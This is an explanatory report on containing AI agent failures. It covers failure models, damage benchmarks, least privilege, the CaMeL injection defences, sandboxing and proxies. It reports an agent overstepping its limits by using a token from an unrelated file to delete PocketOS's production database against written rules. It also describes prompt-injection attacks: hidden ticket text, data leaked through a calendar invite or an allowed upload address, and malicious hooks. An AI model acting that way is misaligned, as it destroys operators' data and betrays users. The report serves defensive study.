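| Ten identities, β = 0.1 | 0.5 | 37% | 0.5% |
| Ten identities, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Ten identities, β = 1 | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

Choosing β is the hard part. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical β of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values where components share their design, environment or maintenance. Engineers can also estimate β by grading a system on a checklist. In the version that *Quantitative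 Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) uses for nuclear control systems, the worst grade in all eight categories gives a β of 30%, and the best grade in all eight gives 0.1%.

Nobody has a comparable data-backed checklist for agents. Ten agents running the same model share much of their design, so 0.1 may well be optimistic. Even different models can fail in the same way. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

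Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems, and their approach suggests a way to estimate the risk for the ten identities. They list what two systems may share, including the model, tools, filters and hosting, and give each shared part its own chance of making both fail. Suppose a flaw in the shared model would expose all ten customers in 0.3% of years, theft from the shared key store in 0.1%, and a bad update to the shared server in 0.1%. The chance of at least one of these in a given year is 1 − 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.5%. Separate key stores would lower it to about 0.4%, while removing the shared flaw in the model would lower it to about 0.2%. These numbers are invented too, but calculating the risk this way helps identify the shared part that most needs attention. The total is probably too low, because systems that share nothing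 can still fail on the same difficult inputs, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the model to three agents that read hazard statements from pages about chemicals and then voted on the answer. They had no measured value for the common-cause share, so they tried values from 0 to 1. Going from 0 to 1 raised their upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%, partly because they defined the share relative to the best agent, which failed in none of its 90 runs. A vote counter that failed 5% of the time raised the estimate more, to 10.8%, even with no common cause among the agents. The shop's equivalent of the vote counter is any single service that all ten identities depend on.

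### Attempts to score the blast radius

Most security tests of agents record only whether an attack succeeded. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark that also measures what the attack changed. The benchmark compares simulated mailboxes, documents and code repositories before and after an attack, and scores each unauthorised change by the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effect spread and the effort needed to recover. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attackers fooled each of two agents 20% of the time, but one agent's damage score was 89 times the other's. The exact multiple depends on how the score weights those factors, but only a drastic change in the weights would remove a gap that large.

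*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses a simpler scale with seven levels. Level 0 is no harm, level 1 is an attempt that some control blocked, and levels 2 and 3 are reversible and irreversible actions that affect only the user. At level 4 the effect reaches someone else, at level 5 the agent gives away or gains access rights, and level 6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions. In one test with GPT-4o mini, a filter that removed dangerous tools cut the recorded success rate from 40% to zero. But in one of the filtered runs, the agent no longer had its email tool and leaked the information by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. An operator who assumed that information could leave only by email would also have missed that route.

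A second defence, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at the two highest severity levels rose from one to three. These are too few runs to conclude that the defence makes successful attacks worse, but the increase is a good reason to report severity alongside the success rate.

Other researchers try to prove a limit in advance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a damage value between 0 and 1, and each agent a damage budget that its actions use up. An agent with 0.2 left of a 0.5 budget cannot touch a resource rated 0.25. An agent that delegates work cannot pass on wider access or a larger budget than its own, so the maximum blast radius cannot grow along the chain. The proof depends on the ratings it starts from. Each rating covers a single resource, so the operator still has to look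 for dangerous combinations. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) separates an agent's direct radius from its effective radius, which includes what it can cause by influencing other agents. In a toy example, one agent's effective radius is four times its direct one.

Some tools work on real deployments. agent-bom's *Blast Radius* describes an open-source program that starts from a known flaw in a software package and finds the tool servers that use the package and the agents that connect to them. It then lists the credentials and tools an attacker would gain and scores the result from 0 to 10. *AgentLens* (2026) maps an agent's workflow and treats a weakness as a real risk only if outside input can get past the built-in safeguards and reach a critical operation through that workflow. This gives a shorter list of weaknesses to fix, though it would leave out mistakes that begin with the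 agent itself.

### What is missing, and what the numbers are good for

None of these methods draws on much data about actual losses, though the ship index did use records of past collisions. For agents, the closest equivalent is a collection of incidents by Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the security company Cyera. They identified 344 cases of damage relevant to companies from 7,246 public reports between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of those cases, an AI system caused direct harm without an attacker. Deletion was the largest group, with 65 cases. But their three main categories add up to 218 cases, which matches neither 344 nor 188, and they expect that companies keep many incidents private. They also don't know how many agents were running, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the cases.

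Surveys don't show how losses from agent failures are distributed. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security company Zenity, found that 47% of organisations had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and that detection and response took hours or even days, but it didn't report the distribution of losses. Many companies may be unable to supply that data, since only 49% can audit every action their agents take (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). There is also no formula for whether a shop will survive the leak of its customer table, whereas a naval architect can calculate from the shape of the hull whether a flooded ship will float.

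With so little evidence, a precise score may do more harm than good by making people confident in a guess. PlainID's *Agent Blast-Radius Simulator*, a vendor's sales tool, shows a blast-radius score of 54 out of 100 and a "breach exposure" of $3,192,000. The page calls the figure directional, but four significant digits imply more precision than anyone has evidence for. Kovrr, also a vendor, argues that a few demonstrations and public incidents can support a range at most, and recommends running the calculation at plausible extremes.

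For the ten customers, the yearly failure probability might be between 1% and 20%, and β between 0.01 and 0.5. The chance of total loss with ten identities then ranges from 0.01% to 10%. This thousandfold range is too wide for setting an insurance premium or deciding how much money to keep in reserve.

The calculation is much more useful for choosing between designs. If the failure probability is the same in both designs, it cancels out of the comparison. The divided design is then between 2 and 100 times less likely to lose everything, so the operator can prefer it without knowing how often agents fail. The comparison could be wrong if dividing the records made each identity easier to break, for instance because staff handled ten keys more carelessly than one. If that raised the yearly failure probability from 5% to 12% and β were 0.5, the chance of total loss would be 6%, slightly above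 the 5% for a single identity. An operator who suspects this should find out how staff would store the ten keys before relying on the calculation.

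## Dividing permissions so that no agent can reach everything

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the company's systems used for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it ran into a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. With one request, the agent deleted the volume, which held the production database, the live one that PocketOS's customers relied on.

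The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. Crane wrote the next day, when Railway still could not say whether the data was recoverable and car rental firms were meeting customers whose bookings they could not see. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company has since recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The loss that Halamish and Tokarev describe as permanent therefore seems to have been temporary.

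The two accounts also differ on the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but this one covered the whole account, and the screen for creating tokens did not make the difference obvious. Both may be partly right, because those limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab does not describe an ordinary token that can change domains but not delete storage. A token limited to the production environment might still have deleted the production database.

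| What happened | Permission boundary that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent read a token in an unrelated file | A separate account for the agent, with access only to the files for its task |
| A token made for domains could delete storage | A token limited to domain changes |
| A test task reached the production database | A token limited to the staging environment |
| One request deleted the volume at once | A second person's approval, or a delay during which someone can cancel |
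| The backups disappeared with the volume | Backups under an account that the token cannot reach |

Any one of the first four boundaries would have saved the database. PocketOS had instead relied on written rules, both Cursor's built-in ones and its own project rules, which warned the agent against destructive commands. Afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the fact doesn't reliably show why it acted, but the deletion is good evidence that the rules were not enough.

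Railway now holds all deletions through its programming interface for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. This delay protects the volume but doesn't stop someone from deleting the data inside it. On Railway's help forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database by running a command inside it asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume. An agent with the database password could cause the same loss without touching the volume. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported a similar accident three months later, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups saved only part of the data.

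### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Most of the boundaries in the table follow from principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of these, least privilege, is the rule that every program and every user should have only the authority the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the rule applies even when nobody is attacking. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after something goes wrong. They added that least privilege gives designers a basis for deciding where to put walls inside a system.

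Separation of privilege is the rule that a sensitive action should need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to trigger it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the right command. An agent can defeat this safeguard without anyone noticing if it has access to both keys. For example, if a payment needs a code that the bank sends by email, an agent that makes payments and manages the mailbox can complete the payment alone.

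Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a failure that least privilege alone does not prevent. A company ran a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and users could choose which file it wrote debugging output to. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

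A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The online shop's support agent becomes one when it obeys white text in a ticket and looks up a thousand customers for an attacker who has no access to the customer table. Hardy's remedy was to require whoever names a file to also supply the right to use it. The user's request to write to the billing file would then have failed, because the user had no right to write to it.

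The equivalent for the shop is a lookup tool that has only the rights of the logged-in customer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests this for a furniture retailer's chatbot. Either the customer supplies credentials when the chatbot tries to start a return, or the system blocks all other customers' data for the whole session. A request for a thousand other customers' details then fails, however persuasive the ticket is. This restriction would not have helped PocketOS, where nobody tricked the agent and the token had too much authority.

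### Identities, keys and approvals

If three agents work through one employee's account, the logs show the same name for all of them, and nobody can cut off one agent without cutting off the other two and the employee. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from staff accounts. The logs should link each action to the agent, the task and the person who asked for it.

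The agent's credentials can then be short-lived and specific. In the design OpenAI describes, assigning a task creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is acting and why. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower credential that works briefly, on one resource and for one kind of action. A separate credential manager can keep long-lived secrets out of the text that the model reads.

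Suppose the shop issues a separate key for each ticket, and each key opens one customer's record and expires after ten minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so with 500 tickets a day, about 3.5 keys (500 × 10 / 1,440) are valid at any moment. A thief who copied every valid key would get three or four customers' records instead of 20,000. The service that issues the keys could still open every record, so it needs the most protection.

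Expiry does little against an agent that already holds a working key, because the agent can do damage before the key expires. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Expiry does help with keys that people forget. If Crane's token had expired when the domain work was finished, it would not have worked when the agent found it.

Another common division separates reading from writing. OpenAI gives the example of a programming agent that a developer asks to fix a bug. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft change, but it cannot put the change into production. If hidden text in the code leads it to disable a security test, the result is a bad draft that someone else can reject. Reading still needs limits. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message does not undo any access it has already had to sensitive records, or prevent them from leaking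 by another permitted route.

When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive only those of its parent's permissions that the subtask needs. If the parent can read orders and issue refunds, and the subtask is to look up a delivery date, the sub-agent gets only read access to orders. If the subtask needs email but the parent has no email access, the sub-agent does not get it unless somebody decides to grant it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same limit one level higher, so that an agent never has more access than its user. Otherwise a junior employee could ask a powerful agent for a file they are not allowed to open, and the agent would again be a confused deputy.

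Even narrow permissions can allow an action that nobody authorised. OpenAI describes an agent that pays invoices and finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier, and the amount may be within its limit, but renewing the subscription means signing a new contract. A person would probably have asked first. OpenAI recommends working out the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone else must decide, and requiring independent approval for anything more consequential.

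The agent must not be able to approve its own actions. Crane suggests making someone type the name of the volume, or confirm by text message or email. An agent can type a name too, so a message to a phone that the agent cannot read is the better safeguard. The approver should also see the action itself, such as "delete the production volume", and not only the agent's description of it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reader could still miss data hidden in an email as non-printing characters. People pay less attention as requests multiply, so operators should require approval only for actions that nobody can reverse. A delay is often enough for deletions, because the data still exists during the delay. It is less useful for an email, because someone would have to inspect the message before the delay ended.

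### A rule for dangerous combinations

In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison called three things the "lethal trifecta" because they are dangerous when combined in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the kind of leak that hidden text in a support ticket could cause.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

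- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes things or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's version is broader than Willison's because C covers changing things, including payments and deletions, as well as sending data.

The shop's agent has all three. Without A, it could answer only people the shop trusts, which would not work for customer support. Without B, it could explain the returns policy but not look up an order. Without C, it could prepare a refund and a reply for staff to send. Meta also allows an agent to change its pair during a session. It might research a product on the web with no access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the shop's records. Any hidden instructions would still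 be in the text the agent had read, but it could not send the records out.

The rule would probably not have protected PocketOS. Neither account mentions any text from an outsider, so the agent apparently had only B and C, the same pair that Meta allows for an internal programming agent. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and offers it as a supplement to least privilege. It gives no measurements of how well the rule works. An operator who checks each agent separately can still go wrong, because two agents that each pass may have all three properties between them, as Spera's proof implies.

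### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some designs let an agent work on hostile text without letting that text determine what the agent does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees against injection. They propose restricting agents so that untrusted input, once read, cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns for doing this, which the table applies to the shop.

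| Pattern | How it could work in the shop | What injected text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "send a link to the last order", and never sees the result | Trigger the wrong item on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the contents of a call, such as the wording of an email |
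| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and returns only a number or a yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer for its own ticket |
| Dual LLM | One language model plans and uses tools without seeing the ticket, and another reads the ticket but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify the values that the program uses |
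| Context minimisation | The system removes the customer's message once the model has turned it into a database query | Distort the query |

They illustrate the patterns with ten case studies but do not measure them, and they expect most systems to need more than one.

The best-studied design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It follows the code-then-execute pattern. A planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program, which for a refund might be:

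```
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
amount = ask_reader("How much does the customer want back?", ticket)
issue_refund(order_for_ticket(4127), amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the second line, it gives the ticket to a reading model that has no tools, and stores the answer as `amount` without showing it to the planning model. The white text may cause the reading model to return the wrong number, but it cannot add a fourth line that emails the customer table. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that an injection cannot add a call but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

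CaMeL therefore also tracks the data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the labels before every tool call. The shop could forbid any refund whose amount comes from a ticket unless that amount is below the price of the order. It could also forbid emailing customer records to anyone not allowed to read them. But the labels can miss indirect leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows with an example that an observer can work out a secret value if the program does one thing when the value is 1 and another when it is 0.

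*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task success. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, with 949 attacks per model. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, however, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

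Most of the security gain came from models that were easy to fool. CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it. With GPT-5.5, an operator adding CaMeL would have had more tasks fail for no measured security benefit. But the attacks did not adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large tests with adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model tested. CaMeL's advantage is that its limits on actions do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

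Tasks fail mainly because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. A person who finds that an order shipped in two parcels will check the second, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already covers that case. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw agents request data about one machine or period, receive data for a similar one, and continue without detecting the mismatch.

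False data is harder to stop than false instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to test 108 attacks that pass off an attacker's text as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender. These attacks don't change the agent's task, so a safeguard that looks for changed instructions doesn't detect them. The table compares the undefended agent, CaMeL's strictest setting, and Progent, which checks each tool call against a written policy.

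| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | 0% | 36.5% |

Separating the two models without tracking the data still let 25.0% of these attacks through. CaMeL's normal setting let through 23.1%, which the researchers attributed to a bug that dropped the labels when the reading model extracted a value. The strict setting stopped all the attacks, but the agent finished only about a third of its work, which few organizations would accept. For most of them, a modest policy on each tool call plus a cap on losses is probably better.

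### Newer versions of CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a messaging service. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treated this text as data, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent trusted everything in its instructions, so it sent the email as well.

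Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. No attack succeeded in 949 attempts, though the true success rate for each model could still be as high as 0.4%. The fix lowered scores on the maintenance tasks by 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect in this way, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for everything it might find on the screen. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's programs in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unrestricted frontier models. An attacker could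 no longer add actions but could still choose among those in the program, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expects to close. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

COBRA, a system in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), narrows that choice by giving each branch its own list of permitted tools and destinations. An agent that takes the cookie branch cannot follow the advertisement to a site not on that branch's list. If the program needs a security-critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it before starting.

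Specific requests help protect an agent even without a new architecture. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted banking tasks by how much the user had left for the agent to decide. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended tasks, 23.2% on those in between and 13.9% on fully specified ones. Each group had few tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the order was mostly the same in other settings. Giving each agent a narrow job therefore seems to limit both what an attacker can reach and how often an attack works.

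### A refund agent in three parts

The shop can apply these ideas without adopting CaMeL, by dividing its refund agent into a reader, a decider and a payer.

The reader is a language model with access to one ticket and nothing else. It fills in a form with the reason, which must be "damaged", "late", "missing", "wrong item" or "other", and the amount requested, which must be a number. Ordinary software rejects anything that does not fit.

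The decider receives the form and the order record, but never the ticket. Software finds the order from the account the customer logged in to, so nothing in the ticket can point to someone else's order. The decider can be another model, or a set of rules if the shop's policy is simple enough. It returns an amount, a refusal or a request for a person to review the case.

The payer is a small conventional program and holds the only credential that can issue refunds. It checks that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket and that the shop has not already refunded it. It sends money only to the card used for the order, and passes any refund above £50 to a member of staff. The payment company also enforces the £50 limit on the credential, so the limit still applies if the payer has a fault.

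If an attacker now tries the white text again, a demand for the last thousand customers' details fails because the reader cannot open the customer table and the form has no field for them. A demand for £5,000 produces a form with 5,000 in the amount field, but the form goes only to a member of staff. An order to pay another card fails because no part of the system accepts a card number.

If the text instead leads the reader to choose "damaged" for a parcel that arrived intact, the form looks like any other, and the attacker probably gets up to £50. A customer could get the same result by lying, and shops already budget for that. The attacker also needs a real order for each attempt. Ten accounts with one order each would therefore yield at most £500, compared with the £72,000 that the undivided agent could have lost in an hour.

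The text can also harm other people. Suppose an honest customer pastes a seller's message into a ticket, and the message contains hidden instructions to enter zero as the amount. The customer gets no refund and may not know why. The shop can reduce this risk by showing customers the completed form and asking them to confirm it.

The limits also help when there is no attacker. If an update made the decider approve every request, the payer would keep issuing refunds of up to £50 each until it reached its daily limit. If the shop normally refunds £2,000 a day and sets that limit at £3,000, the extra loss would be limited to about £1,000 a day. The daily limit creates a smaller problem, because a group of fraudsters could use it up and leave honest customers waiting for staff to lift it.

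The division is easy to undo by accident. Someone will eventually want a "notes" field on the form so that the decider can consider unusual circumstances. Hidden instructions could then reach the decider through the notes, as they passed through the coordinator's summary in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test. The shop should also generate the reply to the customer from the decision alone, because if the model that writes it sees the ticket, injected text can put a malicious link in the reply.

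### The cost of division

Some tickets will not fit the form. For example, a customer may want a replacement sent to a sister who has moved house, and the reader can only choose "other". If that happens with 15% of the shop's 500 daily tickets, staff will spend five hours a day handling 75 tickets at four minutes each. Whether dividing the agent justifies this extra work depends on how much damage the undivided agent could do. It probably does for an agent that handles refunds and customer records, but an agent that only recommends books would hardly need three parts.

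Division also makes work for administrators. An agent divided into three parts needs three identities, and someone has to maintain the form and the rules for each part's keys. A company with 12 agents that each use four systems has 48 grants of access to review. If it divides every agent into three parts and each part still uses all four systems, it has 144. A good division gives most parts fewer systems, but administrators have to work out which ones. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* concludes that detailed policies are hard to write when agents use so many tools and kinds of data, and that there is no known practical way to generate them automatically with high accuracy.

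People avoid controls that take too much effort. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a Railway token produced one with more access than the work required. A narrow token has to be at least as easy to create as a broad one, or busy developers will keep choosing the broad one. The Titanic's builders faced a comparable problem, because higher bulkheads would have blocked the exits that passengers and crew needed.

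Permissions also tend to grow, because someone notices at once when an agent fails for lack of access and grants it, while unneeded access goes unnoticed until the agent misuses it. Even if each grant is reasonable, together they can lead back towards a single agent that can reach everything. Even a cautious company such as Anthropic has widened its agents' access over time. That may well be right, but a company should estimate the blast radius again each time it widens access.

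OpenAI advises requiring a new grant for a sensitive action, so that an agent's reach never expands silently. Operators can go further and make every grant expire, for example after 90 days, unless someone renews it with a reason. Logs can help by showing which permissions an agent has used. An unused permission may still be needed, since the agent that prepares the annual accounts may use a particular table only once a year. It is usually still better to let that permission lapse if a named person can restore it within minutes. If restoring it takes a week, staff will start asking for permanent access to everything they might need.

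## Isolating the place where an agent runs

Narrow keys don't restrict an agent that can find other keys, as PocketOS's agent did. An agent that can run commands can usually read and change whatever its user can, and open connections to other computers. A sandbox, a restricted environment for running a program, blocks most of this access. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) separates two jobs of a sandbox. It has to protect the computer it runs on, where the agent might delete files or install malware, and control the agent's traffic with the outside world, where the agent might send data or attack someone. A sandbox can do one of these jobs well and the other badly.

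### What each boundary separates

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls files, memory and network connections. To open a file, a program makes a system call, a request to the kernel. Isolation methods differ mainly in whether the agent's system calls go to the same kernel as other programs' calls. The table is based on the deployment guide that Anthropic publishes for its agents. The host is the computer that runs the sandbox.

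| Method | What it separates | What the agent still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Files and network addresses that the rules don't allow | The kernel and the installed programs |
| Container | The agent's view of files, running programs and the network | The kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The same, with a substitute kernel that handles most system calls | A small part of the real kernel |
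| Virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |

One flaw in a shared kernel can defeat every container on the machine. In April 2026, UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* warned of a flaw in most Linux distributions released since 2017 that could let an attacker in one container take over the host. Someone published a working exploit within a day. A second kernel flaw that year affected Google Cloud's standard container clusters, but not those using GKE Sandbox, Google's version of gVisor. Google Cloud warns that containers "do not provide a robust security boundary". In the beta-factor model, the shared kernel gives ten containers on one host a common cause of failure.

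A virtual machine removes the shared kernel, but its security depends on the hypervisor and on the software that imitates disks and network cards. Anthropic's guide therefore doesn't assume that virtual machines are always safer than gVisor, while NVIDIA's security testers consider gVisor's guarantees potentially weaker. For most operators, the choice between them matters less than what they put inside. If the virtual machine contains the password to the customer database, the agent can still damage the database even if the host is safe.

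### A boundary that the agent cannot change

The agent must not be able to change whatever enforces the boundary around it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why checks inside the agent's own software are not enough. That software can inspect a command before running it, but has no control over other programs the command starts. Suppose a programming agent may run tests but may not use the network. It can write a test that opens a network connection and then ask to run the tests, which the check will allow. An operating system rule against network access would block the connection, because it applies to every program in the sandbox.

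The agent must also be unable to edit its own restrictions. Many programming agents load settings from files in the project folder. These settings can include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments, often outside the sandbox. An agent that can write a hook may therefore be able to run commands without restrictions later. NVIDIA recommends forbidding agents to change any of these files, even with the user's approval.

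This is hard to do completely. Anthropic's "sandbox runtime" encloses the whole of Claude Code and protects some of these files automatically, but the company's *Choose a sandbox environment* tells operators to block writes to others themselves. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect when it starts, so the list doesn't cover a project that the agent downloads later.

Outsiders have exploited the same settings files. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that worked before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest attack, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it, and Claude Code ran a hook from the project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it loads those settings.

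*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox is effective only if all the agent's relevant actions pass through it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the tools for reading and editing files run outside it under separate permission rules. Hooks and tool servers, the programs that connect an agent to other software, run on the host without restriction. Anthropic therefore advises against relying on this sandbox alone when nobody is watching the agent.

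### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic's May 2026 account describes how the company isolates three of its products. In the chat product claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. A compromised agent could spoil the files in that session and misuse any outside service the user has connected, but it could not reach the user's computer. A flaw in gVisor would mainly threaten Anthropic and its other customers, since they share the servers. The isolation also makes the agent less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot work on files on the user's disk.

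Claude Code runs on the developer's machine and needs access to files there. It originally asked for permission before every write, command or network connection, and approval fatigue set in within weeks. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, which should reduce the fatigue, although Anthropic gives no figures on whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

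A compromised Claude Code could still delete or corrupt the project, or plant a flaw in the code that takes effect when the developer later runs the program outside the sandbox. A process outside the sandbox also decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive hidden instruction or a careless click can cause a command to run outside it.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge whether a shell command is safe. Cowork uses a virtual machine on the user's computer, which can reach only a folder the user chooses and Claude's own settings folder. Credentials stay outside the virtual machine. A compromised agent could damage the chosen folder and anything reachable through services the user connected. Users can make the folder read-only, or allow writing but not deletion. The second option probably protects less than it seems to, because an agent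 that can write to a file may be able to replace its contents with nonsense.

Anthropic has since loosened this design. At first the agent itself ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But Cowork stopped working altogether whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept code execution inside, which it believes made little difference to security. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because they were hard to audit inside and some needed databases on the host. Those servers now run like any other software the user installs, so each one adds to what a compromised agent could damage.

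### What a permitted address allows

Egress control limits where an agent may send data and is enforced outside the agent. The usual tool is a proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through. In one arrangement from Anthropic's guide, the container's only network connection is through a proxy on the host. The proxy checks each address against a list, records the request, and adds any credential the request needs, so the agent never holds it.

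An agent near valuable credentials is safer if only administrators can add to its list of permitted addresses. Claude Code's proxy asks the user to confirm an unfamiliar address, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the sandbox, but someone who has just pasted a colleague's prompt may well approve it. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee whose cloud credentials Claude leaked believed the task was legitimate. NVIDIA recommends company-wide lists of forbidden addresses that users cannot override, but such a list would not include an address that the attacker set up that morning.

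Even a fixed list of allowed destinations can let data out. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor published an attack on it in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic with the attacker's key. The proxy checked the destination and let the upload through because Anthropic was on the list, as it must be for Cowork to work. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that the attacker could then collect the files from that account.

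Anthropic concluded that each entry on the list is a "capability grant", because it permits whatever anyone can do at that address. Documentation it published in October 2025 had already warned that allowing a broad address such as github.com could let data out. For the online shop, permission to contact the payment company to issue refunds also permits the use of every other service at the same address. Restricting what the shop's own key can do would not prevent this, because the attacker can supply a different key.

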